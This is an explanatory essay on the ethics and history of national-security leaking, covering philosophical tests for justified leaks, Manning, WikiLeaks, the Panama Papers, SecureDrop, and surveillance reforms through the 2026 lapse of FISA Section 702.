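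A defender of secrecy could answer that insiders shouldn't weigh the reasons for and against leaking at all. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that some duties exclude other reasons from consideration, much as an order is supposed to settle what a soldier does. Delmas replies that Raz's main example is the duty to obey the law, and that most people accept that citizens may still judge an objectionable law for themselves. She also doubts that governments need as much secrecy as they claim. Tribunals at Guantanamo Bay once hid evidence from detainees on security grounds, and she says that giving them basic procedural protections since 2006 has not endangered the country.

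Officials also complain that leaks damage trust in government. Delmas agrees, but she thinks trust is worth having only in institutions that deserve it. She concedes that distrust can spread to agencies that have done nothing wrong.

She sets three conditions for a justified leak:

- The government is concealing serious wrongdoing, or a policy that the public ought to know about and debate.
- The insider has tried lawful ways to make the information public, unless there is reason to think they would be useless.
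- The insider takes serious precautions against harm, including editing the material and choosing the recipient carefully.

Delmas doesn't treat these as a strict checklist. She thinks Chelsea Manning should have had the diplomatic cables edited before release, and that this failure weakens the justification for the leak but doesn't necessarily defeat it. The exception for useless channels gives leakers a lot of discretion, because they decide whether a complaint would be pointless, and someone who already distrusts the agency will tend to think so.

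### Does a leaker have to accept punishment?

Snowden's flight raised the question of whether a leaker who avoids legal punishment can claim to be practicing civil disobedience. John Rawls, whose account of civil disobedience is the usual starting point, defined it as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of law, usually aimed at changing a law or policy. On his account, the protester shows respect for the law in general by giving fair notice and accepting the legal consequences.

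An essay in Just Security sets out the case against Snowden, which is that accepting the penalty shows a protester is sincere, and that Snowden owed that much to a legal system he had benefited from. Aftergood thinks fleeing was arguably a worse breach of faith than breaking the secrecy agreement. He quotes T. S. Ellis, the judge in an earlier leak case, who said in 2009 that he could accept a leaker breaking the law to save the country, but "then one has to take the consequences".

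Scheuerman (2014), in *Civil disobedience for an age of total surveillance*, argued that the Obama administration should show Snowden clemency because there was no independent global legal system in which he could defend his claims. Scheuerman thinks Snowden respected the law even though he fled from it. A defendant who submits to secret, arbitrary or brutal proceedings may become complicit in a government's attack on the rule of law.

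Brownlee (2016), in *The Civil Disobedience of Edward Snowden*, defends Snowden but rejects this argument. She thinks he plainly fails Rawls's test, since he gave no notice and fled, and that the prospect of an unfair trial doesn't change that. She objects to the test itself because giving notice would have let the authorities stop him, and because accepting a penalty proves little about a protester's respect for the law when going to prison can simply be good strategy. She defines civil disobedience more broadly, as a constrained, conscientious and communicative breach of law that expresses opposition to a law or policy and a desire for lasting change. Snowden qualifies because he named himself, explained his reasons, and accepted the risk of punishment and the loss of the life he had in America. *Charting Dissent* argues instead that whistleblowing is a distinct form of dissent against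 unchecked government secrecy, separate from both civil disobedience and conscientious objection.

Brownlee seems right that Snowden doesn't fit Rawls's definition of civil disobedience, but that doesn't determine whether he should have leaked. A person can be right to publish a document but wrong to flee afterwards, and accepting prison would not excuse a leak that got an informer killed.

Her word "communicative" is more useful because it separates Snowden and Ellsberg, who were trying to persuade their fellow citizens, from Hall. Hall's plan didn't require anyone in America to change their mind or even know what he had done, and he made no public statement about it for half a century. It is therefore hard to call his leak civil disobedience, even on a broad definition.

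### A defence for American leakers

These arguments are of little use in an American court. *The Public Interest Defense* (Thoelecke, 2026) explains that the Espionage Act treats motive as irrelevant, so a leaker can't ask a jury to acquit because the public benefited. According to *Implications of our post subpoena world* (2018), the Justice Department reads the Act as requiring proof only that the leaker had reason to believe the disclosure could harm the United States or help a foreign country, not that it did.

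Congress has shown little interest in making an exception for leakers. In 2000, Aftergood notes, both houses passed a bill that would have made every unauthorised disclosure of classified information a felony, and President Clinton vetoed it. A bill that three members of Congress reintroduced in 2022 would have required proof of intent to harm the United States or help a foreign government. But it excluded people with security clearances who had signed secrecy agreements, so it wouldn't have helped most leakers, and it still failed. The right to free speech doesn't protect leakers either, since the Supreme Court has rejected free speech claims from government employees in related cases.

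Boot argues in *No Right to Classified Public Whistleblowing* that a defence for leakers can't rest on their individual rights and should be a justification defence instead. The best-known proposal, Benkler's *A Public Accountability Defense for National Security Leakers and Whistleblowers* (2014), also avoids relying on rights, and compares a leak to an electric fuse. Secretive organisations can talk themselves into serious mistakes, and their overseers can make the same ones. Conscience is useful because it doesn't follow the organisation's procedures, so officials can't predict who will object.

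His defence would work in two stages. The leaker would first have to show three things:

1. A reasonable person could see the disclosed actions as illegal, or as systemic error, incompetence or malfeasance.
2. The leaker took reasonable steps to limit the harm.
3. The leaker used a channel reasonably aimed at informing the public.

The burden would then shift to the government, which would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the harm was specific, imminent and substantial, and that it outweighed the benefits a person could reasonably have expected. The government could not count the embarrassment of having its own wrongdoing exposed as harm. Benkler points out that if it could, a more serious government crime would leave the leaker with a weaker defence.

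A later court ruling that the exposed practice was illegal, or a new law passed in response to the leak, would be conclusive proof that the disclosure was in the public interest. Under these rules, Snowden would have a strong defence for leaking the Verizon order, given the Second Circuit's ruling and the USA FREEDOM Act. He would have much more trouble defending the leak of files on military operations, although Benkler would give him credit for relying on experienced newspapers to filter them.

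The proposal's use of hindsight is odd because a leaker has to decide before anyone knows how the courts or Congress will respond, and even a sound disclosure may prompt little response. Benkler also admits that his rules would give the executive a perverse incentive not to study what a leak had revealed.

He supports the proposal by attributing twelve to fourteen of sixteen national security cases from the preceding decade to insiders' loss of faith in the legitimacy of what the government was doing. His claim is close to the hypothesis that a loss of legitimacy causes leaks, but the count is weak evidence for it. The count includes the four critics of the Trailblazer programme who, by his own account, gave nothing to the press. Like the databases, it leaves out everyone who lost faith and stayed silent.

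Canada allows a public-interest defence. Section 15 of its Foreign Interference and Security of Information Act covers officials permanently bound to secrecy who reveal an offence they reasonably believe someone is committing in the course of government work. The public interest in disclosure must outweigh the interest in secrecy. The official must normally have raised the matter with a senior official and then a review body, and received no response within a reasonable time. The defence could protect someone who reports a crime, but not someone who reveals a lawful programme because they think it deserves public debate.

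### Five tests for a leak

The proposals have a good deal in common, though they don't match exactly:

| Test | Sagar | Delmas | Benkler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious wrong or public interest | Abuse of public authority, with clear evidence | Serious wrongdoing, or a policy the public ought to debate | Illegality or systemic failure, reasonably believed |
| Last resort | Not among the five conditions | Lawful attempts first, unless useless | Not required |
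| Minimal disclosure | As limited as possible | Careful editing | Selection, redaction or a careful recipient |
| Suitable recipient | No separate condition, but the leaker should act openly | Someone who will handle the material carefully | A channel likely to reach the public |
| Care for those harmed | No disproportionate threat to public safety | Serious precautions | Reasonable steps to limit harm |

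Thoelecke would add a last-resort rule to Benkler's defence, requiring leakers to show that they had exhausted official channels or that trying them would have been futile.

Ellsberg passes all five tests fairly comfortably. The Pentagon Papers showed that presidents had misled the public about a war. He spent more than a year looking for a senator to release them, held back the volumes on peace contacts, and gave the rest to newspapers that could check what they printed. Nobody has identified anyone the leak harmed. Benkler calls it the paradigm case. Snowden's disclosure of the phone records does well on the first test, but he took so many documents that it is hard to say he took only what he needed.

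Handing over technology is much harder to justify. A description of implosion shows how to detonate plutonium, but it is not evidence that anyone lied or broke the law, so it does not expose wrongdoing as the first test is ordinarily understood. The public has a strong interest in knowing that its government is building such a weapon and what it intends to do with it, but people do not need the design to judge either.

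An insider could at least try official channels before handing over weapon secrets. Niels Bohr went to heads of government, and the Franck Report later appealed to the US government. Nobody has found a record of Hall doing anything similar.

The test of minimal disclosure is harder to meet for a weapon design, because the details that make it useful also make it dangerous. Ellsberg could withhold four volumes and still make his point, but if Hall had withheld whatever might help someone build a bomb, he would have had no reason to hand over the rest.

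The choice of recipient also makes the leak harder to justify. Only an organisation able to build the weapon can use the design, and it will normally want to keep the design secret. No editor removes the most dangerous parts first. Benkler's defence specifically excludes leaks to foreign governments and private parties that are not meant to reach the public.

A leaker can black out an informer's name, but can't protect the people a new owner might one day use a weapon against, because the leaker doesn't know who they are and can't take the design back. Handing over a weapon can readily pass only one of the five tests, last resort.

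The danger of the technology accounts for much of this. An insider who leaked the recipe for a safe medicine that a company refused to sell would also be handing over technology, but would have far less trouble with the harm test. A leak to a newspaper can also expose more than conduct. In 1942 Morton Seligman, a US Navy officer, leaked decoded Japanese messages to a reporter, whose story could have revealed that the Americans were reading Japan's naval codes. Benkler would deny Seligman the defence because the leak exposed no wrongdoing and could have deprived the country of a vital capability during a war.

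### When the monopoly is the wrong

Hall's defenders can argue that these tests assume the wrong is hidden and that publicity can help put it right, which is a better reply than insisting that he passed them. If one country had a weapon that no other country could resist, everyone else would live at its mercy even if its citizens knew all about the weapon, debated it for years and voted to keep it to themselves.

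The usual case for obedience is also weaker here. On Delmas's account, people should respect a democracy's allocation of power because its citizens settled it together. Foreigners had no part in that decision, and they are the ones under threat. If the monopoly itself is a serious wrong, a leaker can reinterpret the other tests by arguing that no official channel will end it, that nothing less than a working design will, and that the only useful recipient is another power that can build the weapon.

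This argument shows that public debate in one country can't settle every objection to secrecy, but it is much less convincing as a reason for one insider to arm a rival. If Hall's leak worked, it would leave people in every other country at the mercy of two governments instead of one. He chose the second government, and those people had no more say in his choice than in the original monopoly.

The argument also depends on a prediction that two armed rivals will restrain each other. The prediction might be right, but an insider who gets it wrong may contribute to a war, and being right that a monopoly is unjust does not help the insider predict how the rivals will behave. The Korean War shows how hard it would be to judge, even afterwards, whether they had restrained each other.

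Publicity could also have had some effect. Voters can't remove a monopoly just by discussing it, but they can press for inspections, a treaty or shared control, which is roughly what Bohr and the Franck group wanted. A leak that revealed only that the bomb project existed could have started that argument, exposing conduct without giving away the design. Hall later claimed he had meant to do something close to this.

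The argument is strongest in an emergency. If the owner of a weapon were about to use it for conquest, and giving a rival the design were the only way to stop that in time, the insider might be justified. Few insiders will ever know that much, and by his own account Hall didn't know it either.

### Who may judge a secret?

Someone has to apply each of these tests, and the public can't do it before a leak because it doesn't know the secret. Sagar's objection to self-appointed judges is therefore hard to avoid. An insider who says the public would want to know is guessing, and the guess may be self-serving.

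Handing the decision to official overseers doesn't fully solve the problem. In *The ethics of whistleblowing*, Bellaby (2018) argues that bringing overseers into the secret only creates another layer of people whom nobody can observe. Sagar similarly worries that citizens couldn't see enough to know whether to trust independent panels.

Aftergood is more hopeful, citing an American appeals panel that completely overturned agencies' classification decisions in 27% of the cases it reviewed between 1996 and 2012 and partly overturned them in another 41%. Those figures are good evidence that officials sometimes overrule other officials. But people presumably appealed the decisions they thought weakest, and removing needless secrecy from a document is easier than admitting to a secret abuse.

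Delmas would leave some judgement to the individual, as people do with unjust laws, and rely on her other conditions to limit the damage from a mistaken leak. Benkler would let the insider act first and have a court judge the decision afterwards. Neither approach avoids the unilateralist's curse, but a later review can correct some mistakes.

Other people can review a leaker's decision only if the leak gives them something to examine. Readers of the Pentagon Papers, including judges and members of Congress, could decide for themselves whether Daniel Ellsberg had been right to release them. Theodore Hall's report went from the secret American atomic bomb programme to the secret Soviet one, and the American public didn't learn that he had sent it until the 1990s, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

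## How copying and anonymous submission changed leaking

Daniel Ellsberg and Anthony Russo spent months photocopying the Pentagon Papers at night. In 2010 Chelsea Manning copied about 250,000 diplomatic cables in thirteen days, in the background while she worked as an army intelligence analyst. Digital files made secrets much easier to copy, and anonymous submission systems gave sources a new way to hand them over.

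| Leak | Volume | Time spent copying | People who copied it | Who checked it before publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon Papers, 1971 | About 7,000 pages | Months | Two, with some help | Newspaper editors |
| Manning's files, 2010 | More than 700,000 documents | About three and a half months, on and off | One | Newspapers checked what they printed, but WikiLeaks later published many files with names left in |
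| Panama Papers, 2016 | 11.5 million files | Unknown | One known source | About 400 journalists |

### Chelsea Manning's leak

Manning gave her fullest explanation in February 2013, when she pleaded guilty to ten lesser charges before a military court. In *Transcript* (O'Brien, 2013), a journalist's record of the hearing, she said she copied the first files, the army's incident reports from Iraq and Afghanistan, as backups for her unit and not to leak them. She saved them around the new year of 2010, taking about a week for each war. She took a copy to her quarters on 8 January and carried it home to America on leave.

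American prosecutors alleged that Manning had set out to leak earlier than that. *The Government of the United States of America v Julian Paul Assange*, Baraitser's 2021 English extradition judgment, summarises their allegation that she had been searching military networks since late November 2009 for items on a list of "Most Wanted Leaks". WikiLeaks, a website that accepted secret documents from anonymous sources, had published the list.

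Manning said she wanted the incident reports to start a public debate about the military and American foreign policy. She tried newspapers first. A woman at The Washington Post told her the editors would have to see the material before deciding, and Manning didn't think the woman took her seriously. She left a message for The New York Times and heard nothing. She thought of going to Politico's offices, but a blizzard made it hard to travel. On 3 February she sent the reports to WikiLeaks.

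She complained to a superior about the Iraqi police's detainees a month later, so being told to "drop it" cannot explain the first leak. She also sent WikiLeaks documents about the detainees, but it wanted more evidence and never published them. She had planned to give the video of the Baghdad helicopter attack to Reuters, which had requested it under freedom of information law. After WikiLeaks published another of her documents within hours of receiving it, she sent the video there instead.

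She leaked the diplomatic cables last, and her reason for doing so is the closest she came to rejecting secrecy itself. She had read an argument for open diplomacy, the idea that states should not make secret deals with each other, and decided the cables ought to be public. She also admitted that she had not been absolutely certain the cables were harmless, as she had been with the other files.

Manning probably had other motives besides principle. She was lonely in her unit and chatted almost daily with a WikiLeaks contact, who she thought was probably its founder, Julian Assange, or someone close to him. She later realised she had valued the friendship more than he had. On 10 March she told him she had almost nothing left to send. He replied that "curious eyes never run dry in my experience", and eighteen days later she began downloading the cables. She said nobody at WikiLeaks had pressured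 her, but she may still have wanted to please a friend.

In May 2010 Manning described the leak in online chats with Adrian Lamo, a former hacker, who reported her. In July 2013 a military judge convicted her of violating the Espionage Act but acquitted her of aiding the enemy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Manning's disclosures imperiled U.S. troops, ex-general says* (2013). She faced up to 136 years in prison and was sentenced to 35. President Obama commuted the sentence in January 2017, and she left prison that May.

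### Publishing the names

WikiLeaks published about 75,000 incident reports from Afghanistan in July 2010 and about 400,000 from Iraq in October. Manning had taken about 90,000 Afghan reports, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *WikiLeaks Founder Pleads Guilty and Is Sentenced*, so WikiLeaks apparently held some back. But The New York Times found the names of scores of Afghans in the published reports. Manning had assured WikiLeaks that the reports contained nothing to identify sources.

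Five newspapers, including The Guardian and The New York Times, worked with WikiLeaks on the cables and removed names from the ones they published. In September 2011 WikiLeaks put all of the roughly 250,000 cables online with the names left in, and all five newspapers condemned the release. WikiLeaks' defenders reply that the archive was already circulating because a book by two Guardian journalists had printed the password to an encrypted copy.

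Assange said in 2010 that WikiLeaks was "not obliged to protect other people's sources". American prosecutors eventually charged him with 18 offences, but the charges for publishing covered only documents that named informants. Baraitser, the judge in the extradition case, rejected his claim to have acted as a responsible journalist because he had decided to risk the safety of people whose circumstances he knew nothing about.

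In March 2024 Sharp and Johnson found in *Julian Paul Assange v Government of the United States of America* (2024) that Assange had an arguable appeal on three grounds, including possible prejudice at trial because he was not American. Three months later he pleaded guilty to conspiring with Manning to obtain and disclose defence secrets. The judge sentenced him to the 62 months he had already spent in a British prison, and he went home to Australia. He also had to tell WikiLeaks to destroy classified material, according to OPB's *WikiLeaks founder Julian Assange is free, ending years-long legal saga* (2024). The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press pointed out that, because of the plea, American courts never considered the government's theory that publishing secrets online is a crime in itself.

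### How much harm it did

The American government told the English court that the disclosures had put well over a hundred people at risk, and about fifty had sought and received its help. Some had to flee their countries. Others disappeared, though the government could not prove that WikiLeaks was the cause. Letters from Osama bin Laden's compound showed that he had obtained the Afghan reports and the cables. Robert Carr, the retired general who had led the Pentagon's review of the damage, testified at Manning's sentencing that sources had stopped talking. He also said foreign governments' complaints had stalled talks on moving detainees out of Guantanamo.

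Courthouse News' *Military Fails to Link Leaks With Any Deaths* reports that Carr did not identify anyone who had died because of the leaks and had never heard of anyone named in the Afghan reports being killed. The Taliban claimed to have executed an informant named in the files, but his name was not in them. Robert Gates, a former defence secretary, called the rhetoric about harm "fairly significantly overwrought". Fox News reported that the judge at Assange's plea hearing noted that the government had indicated there was "no personal victim".

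BuzzFeed News obtained the review's 2011 report and concluded that the leaks had done no real harm to American interests. That conclusion goes further than the passages it quotes. According to one, which concerns only American leaders in Iraq, the Iraq files would have no direct personal impact on them. According to another, the Afghan files could do "serious damage" to informants and other Afghans. More than half the report is still secret. It is dated June 2011, so it could not have covered what happened after WikiLeaks published the unredacted cables that September.

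The lack of known deaths is weaker evidence than it seems, because officials warned some people and moved others to safety, and could not find everyone. It is also hard to know why someone was killed in a war. The leak probably endangered many people, though there is no proof that it killed anyone. Much of this danger was avoidable, since the newspapers reported on the same documents without publishing the names.

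### The Panama Papers

The Panama Papers were far larger than Manning's leak, but journalists controlled what was published. The papers came from Mossack Fonseca, a Panamanian law firm that sold anonymous offshore companies. They took up 2.6 terabytes, compared with 1.73 gigabytes for the diplomatic cables Manning leaked, according to Nieman Lab; that is about 1,500 times as much data. An AI model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, would take up 2 terabytes.

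The Panama Papers source contacted the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung under the name John Doe. In an exchange that Worldcrunch reprinted, he or she claimed to be in danger, refused ever to meet, and wanted to "make these crimes public". According to Ponsford's *Panama Papers* (2016), about 400 journalists from 109 news organisations spent a year going through the files. When Finland's tax authorities demanded the material, the broadcaster Yle refused, arguing that future sources would stay silent. The ICIJ, the journalists' consortium that ran the project, estimates that governments have recovered at least $1.3 billion because of it.

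Nobody has publicly identified John Doe, so it is unclear whether the source was an insider. The case is good evidence of what one anonymous person can leak, but not of how often insiders who object to secrecy will do so.

### SecureDrop

WikiLeaks offered Manning both an anonymous way to submit documents and a publisher. SecureDrop, which the Freedom of the Press Foundation launched in 2013, provides only anonymous submission. Newsrooms install it so that sources can send files and messages without revealing who they are, even to the journalists. It also isolates incoming files from the newsroom's other computers, according to the Tor Project's *SecureDrop*. Usually a few employees check the inbox and pass anything promising to a suitable reporter, who may reject it.

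According to the Freedom of the Press Foundation, more than 60 news outlets use SecureDrop, including The New York Times, The Washington Post and ProPublica. The foundation's *2025 Impact Report* describes a surge of interest in whistleblower technology after the 2024 American election. In a separate post on SecureDrop's development in 2025, the foundation wrote that journalists now depend more on insiders because public records requests have become less effective, and that government workers have become more afraid to talk. The foundation maintains SecureDrop and campaigns for press freedom, so it has reasons to stress the need for the software.

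With an anonymous submission system, the Washington Post could have looked at Manning's files without first trusting a stranger on the phone. It might still have rejected them, but if it had published them, its editors would probably have removed the names.

### Size, risk and editing

Easier copying mainly makes leaks bigger. Ellsberg knew the study well enough to hold back four volumes, and every extra page took time to copy. Manning could copy a whole database almost as easily as a small part of it, so she had less reason to choose what to take. She also needed no accomplice. When she asked her boyfriend what he would do with documents that the public ought to see, he was confused, and she dropped the subject. People who can copy an archive alone are less likely to hear an objection before they leak it.

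Anonymity lowers the expected punishment for leaking, which is roughly the chance of being caught multiplied by the penalty. An insider who expects ten years in prison if caught, and thinks the chance of that is 50%, faces an expected punishment of five years. If an anonymous system cuts the chance to 5%, the expected punishment falls to six months. Insiders decide based on the risk they perceive, which may be much lower than the real one, as it probably was for Manning.

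Both changes can increase leaking without changing anyone's view of secrecy. In the hypothetical organisation of 10,000 insiders, suppose technology doubled both the share who had a means of disclosure and the share willing to face the consequences. The number of leakers would rise from two to eight, even if the number who judged the secrecy illegitimate stayed at 1,000.

A publisher's lack of an editor affects what the public sees and who is endangered, but only after the insider has decided to leak. The Panama Papers leak was enormous and anonymous, yet it still had editors. WikiLeaks did some editing, rejecting the documents on the Iraqi police, but it did not reliably protect the people named in the files.

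### Whether leaks became more frequent

Agencies made an average of about 31 leak referrals a year to the Justice Department from 2005 to 2009, according to Herbig. Referrals rose from 33 in 2010 to 55 in 2013, then fell to 18 in 2015, according to the Federation of American Scientists. They rose again to 37 in 2016 and 120 in 2017, before falling to 88 in 2018 (Federation of American Scientists, 2019).

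This pattern doesn't fit a steady rise driven by technology. Referrals fell in the two years after SecureDrop's launch, and they jumped in 2017, when a new president took office. Some of the jump probably reflected more leaking, since newspapers were obtaining material from inside the White House. But agencies also choose which leaks to report, and according to POGO, the CIA drove the increase. Euronews (2019) reported that Attorney General Jeff Sessions responded by tripling the number of active leak investigations.

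The number of referrals also doesn't measure the size of leaks. A leaked memo and a leaked archive can each count as one case, so leaks could have become a thousand times larger without changing the total.

Prosecutions are an even poorer measure of how often people leak. By August 2013 the Obama administration had used the Espionage Act against seven people for leaking to the media, compared with three under all earlier presidents, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *11 who leaked to news media ... and faced espionage charges*. Some of those leaks happened before Obama took office. Thomas Drake, for example, was in touch with his reporter while George W. Bush was president. The Washington Times (2017) put the final total under Obama at eight or more, while agencies made 315 referrals between 2009 and 2016. Prosecutors could have doubled the number of prosecutions by pursuing a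 slightly larger share of those referrals, even if nobody leaked more often.

Prosecutions can also rise because leakers have become easier to identify. In 2017 Reality Winner, an NSA contractor, mailed The Intercept a classified report on Russian attempts to hack American election systems. The FBI told a court that NSA records showed only six people had printed the report, and that only one of the six, Winner, had email contact with the outlet on her work computer. Agents arrested her before the story appeared, and in 2018 a judge sentenced her to 63 months in prison.

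## Reforms after major leaks and whether they restored trust

Arresting a leaker, as the FBI did with Reality Winner, may deter other insiders, but it gives them no reason to see the secrecy as more legitimate. Governments have also responded to leaks by changing what they keep secret and who oversees it. If some people leak because they think secrecy is illegitimate, these reforms ought to prevent some leaks.

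### What changed in the 1970s

In December 1974 the journalist Seymour Hersh reported in The New York Times that the CIA had illegally spied on American opponents of the Vietnam War. A month later the Senate created a temporary committee under Senator Frank Church to investigate the intelligence agencies. The committee found that the FBI had tried to disrupt civil rights and anti-war groups, that the CIA had opened Americans' mail and plotted to kill foreign leaders, and that the NSA had obtained copies of millions of international telegrams.

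The Church Committee could publish its findings but could not stop any programme. The Senate set up a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House did the same in 1977. Members of both can study secret programmes and vote on funding for them, though they normally can't tell the public what they learn.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 added court review of wiretaps. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the government generally has to show a special court probable cause to believe that its target is a foreign power or an agent of one. The court can stop a wiretap, but it works in secret and usually hears only the government's side.

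Leaks were one cause of these reforms. Daniel Ellsberg contributed by accident. Nixon's aides responded to his leak of the Pentagon Papers by having his psychiatrist's office burgled. In 1973 the CIA's director, James Schlesinger, learned that the agency had helped one of the men behind the burglary, and he ordered employees to report anything else that might be illegal. Their reports filled almost 700 pages and covered some of the abuses that Hersh later exposed.

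But the reforms had other causes. In 1971 burglars from outside the FBI stole files from one of its offices and mailed them to newspapers. The Supreme Court ruled in 1972 that the government needed a warrant to wiretap domestic groups, and the Watergate scandal turned many voters and legislators against presidential secrecy. One leak set reform back. After the journalist Daniel Schorr obtained a House report on intelligence that the House had voted not to release, members spent months investigating the leak instead of the intelligence agencies.

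The new overseers often knew about problems but could do little to fix them. In 2003, after a briefing on the NSA's warrantless surveillance, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to the vice president that he couldn't evaluate the programme because he was not allowed to consult staff or experts. He kept a sealed copy of the letter. Ten years later Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper about the collection of Americans' data, and Clapper answered falsely. Wyden knew the true answer from secret briefings but could not reveal it.

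FISA also gave insiders a rule for judging secret programmes. Thomas Tamm worked in the Justice Department office that prepared applications to the FISA court, and he called The New York Times after learning that some surveillance was bypassing the court. Without the 1978 law, he would have had much less reason to think the programme was illegal. So a reform that officials later evade may produce more objectors than no reform.

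### Monitoring employees and protecting complainants

President Obama signed Executive Order 13587 in October 2011, after Chelsea Manning's leak. It required every agency with classified networks to run an insider-threat programme to spot employees who might steal or leak secrets. Under standards issued the following year, agencies had to monitor what people did on classified networks, combine this with personnel and security records, and train staff to report suspicious colleagues. The order bars these programmes from trying to deter or detect lawful whistleblowing. But someone who reads files outside their job may be preparing a complaint or a leak, and it is hard to tell which from monitoring.

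A year later Obama issued Presidential Policy Directive 19, which forbids agencies to punish intelligence employees for complaining through authorised channels. It treats revoking a security clearance as punishment, a protection Thomas Drake had lacked, and lets an employee who loses an internal appeal ask for a review by three inspectors general. The directive doesn't protect anyone who goes to a journalist. Snowden could not rely on it even for an internal complaint, because he was a contractor. Congress did not clearly protect intelligence contractors by law until January 2018.

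After Snowden's disclosures, the government began declassifying important FISA court opinions, partly because civil liberties groups were suing for them. The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 required the government to review significant opinions for declassification, allowed outside lawyers to argue before the court, and ended the bulk collection of phone records.

| Reform | What it changed | Effect on a potential leaker |
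|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13587 (2011) | Agencies monitor people who use classified networks | Makes copying files riskier |
| Presidential Policy Directive 19 (2012) | Agencies may not punish internal complaints | Makes it safer to report wrongdoing internally |
| Declassified court opinions (from 2013) | Outsiders can read how judges interpret surveillance law | Partly meets the objection that the public should decide |
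| USA FREEDOM Act (2015) | Phone companies keep the records, and the NSA needs court approval for those linked to a particular suspect | Removes the best-known programme that insiders objected to |

Monitoring has a mixed record. Snowden began his mass downloading nine months after Obama signed the order, at a Hawaii site where, according to Reuters, the NSA had not yet installed its latest anti-leak software. Jack Teixeira, a young airman who posted military secrets in an online chat group, was caught in 2023. His superiors had twice warned him about his handling of classified information, so the failure was mostly that people did not act on what they had noticed. He seems to have wanted to impress his friends, a motive that no reform of surveillance law would have affected.

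The little available evidence suggests that the whistleblower directive is weak. In 2018 The Daily Beast described an unpublished official review of 190 complaints of reprisal at six intelligence agencies. The agencies had ruled for the complainant in only one case, which took 742 days. Some of the other complaints were presumably unfounded, but that record would discourage an employee deciding whether to trust the system.

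The phone-records reform had more effect. A leak, two years of public argument and a new law led to the end of a programme that officials had called essential. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, reported in 2020 that the replacement programme had cost $100 million over four years and led to one significant investigation. The NSA had already suspended it, and the legal authority behind it has since expired.

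### Section 702 after the 2026 deadline

Section 702 of FISA, which Congress added in 2008, covers a much more valuable programme. It lets the NSA, the FBI and other agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without a court order for each target. The FISA court approves the general procedures once a year. Section 702 gave parts of President George W. Bush's secret surveillance programme a legal basis, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026), and Snowden's documents revealed how the agencies used the law.

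The agencies also collect the messages of Americans who communicate with those targets, and the FBI can search for them without a warrant. Declassified court opinions, rather than leaks, revealed some of the FBI's misuse of this power. Nextgov reports that the bureau has admitted to improper searches for people involved in the Capitol riot of January 2021 and for people arrested during the racial justice protests of 2020.

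Congress renewed Section 702 for two years in April 2024 and made 56 changes to the law, according to CyberScoop's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB)*. Some changes restricted the FBI. Under another, the FISA court should generally consult independent experts, as JURIST's *Controversy and Change* (2024) describes. But the law also widened the range of companies that the government can compel to help. Goitein (2026), a critic of Section 702, told Congress that this had vastly expanded the programme's potential reach.

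The next deadline was 20 April 2026. Some lawmakers held out for a warrant requirement, and Guariglia celebrated the resulting ten-day extension in *Keep Pushing* (2026). Congress eventually moved the deadline to 12 June. Attempts at another temporary extension then failed in both parties, according to ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026), and Section 702 lapsed.

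Collection continued anyway, because the FISA court had approved a year of surveillance in March and the law keeps existing orders in force until they expire on 17 March 2027. After that, the government would generally need an individual order for each target. Courts issued 1,437 FISA orders based on probable cause in 2017, according to HSToday's *ODNI Releases Annual Transparency Report on Use of National Security Authorities*. Section 702 had 349,823 targets in 2025, so a full return to individual orders would end most of this surveillance.

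Officials want to avoid that. The government says more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702 (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). In November 2026 the leading Democrats on the two congressional intelligence committees were pushing to restore Section 702 before a new Congress took over. Supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*), but by 18 November negotiators had not settled whether to include it (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, 2026).

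The public still can't read the March court order behind the current surveillance. In the spring, the top Republican and the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee asked the government to publish it within 15 days, but it was still unpublished in early December. Declassification after several months helps historians and litigants much more than it helps voters whose representatives are deciding now.

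### A watchdog with one member

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board can see classified material that journalists and most legislators can't. Congress created it on the recommendation of the 9/11 Commission. According to the Office of Sen. Ron Wyden (2025), the board has published influential reports on the phone records and Section 702. It has five seats and needs at least three members to conduct oversight business.

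The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has had one member since early 2025, when President Trump removed its three Democrats. In May 2025, federal judge Reggie Walton ruled that the firing of two of them was illegal (Nextgov, *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body*, 2025). The D.C. Circuit suspended that ruling on 1 July (*LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, 2025). It then put the case on hold until the Supreme Court had decided a similar one (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, 2025).

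The Supreme Court has since ruled that presidents may fire members of independent agencies at will, according to Law360's *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits*. The board members' chances in their own case look poor. It was still pending in mid-November 2026, when *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) urged the appeals court to side with them.

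The remaining member, Beth Williams, is a Republican who served in the Justice Department during Trump's first term. In April 2026, PCLOB staff published the *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702*. The report praised the programme and warned that the FBI might now be searching for Americans' information too rarely. Critics told Nextgov that a report from a one-member board could not count as independent. The board replied that its staff were following rules adopted in 2024, when it still had a quorum.

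The staff may be right about the FBI. But a watchdog reassures sceptics mainly when they believe it could have reached a different conclusion, and that is harder to believe when the president can fire its members. The weakness predates 2025. The Intercept's *The Government's Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017) reported that the board had also shrunk to one member by March 2017.

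### Less surveillance, or just better rules for it

In 2017 the French researcher Félix Tréguer described a "Snowden paradox", in which disclosures that were supposed to restrain surveillance had led governments to pass laws authorising what they had previously done in secret. Jack Goldsmith, a former Justice Department official, had made a similar observation in Lawfare a year earlier, but he welcomed the outcome. He argued that Snowden had forced the American agencies to explain themselves, and that their programmes had a firmer legal basis after the debate.

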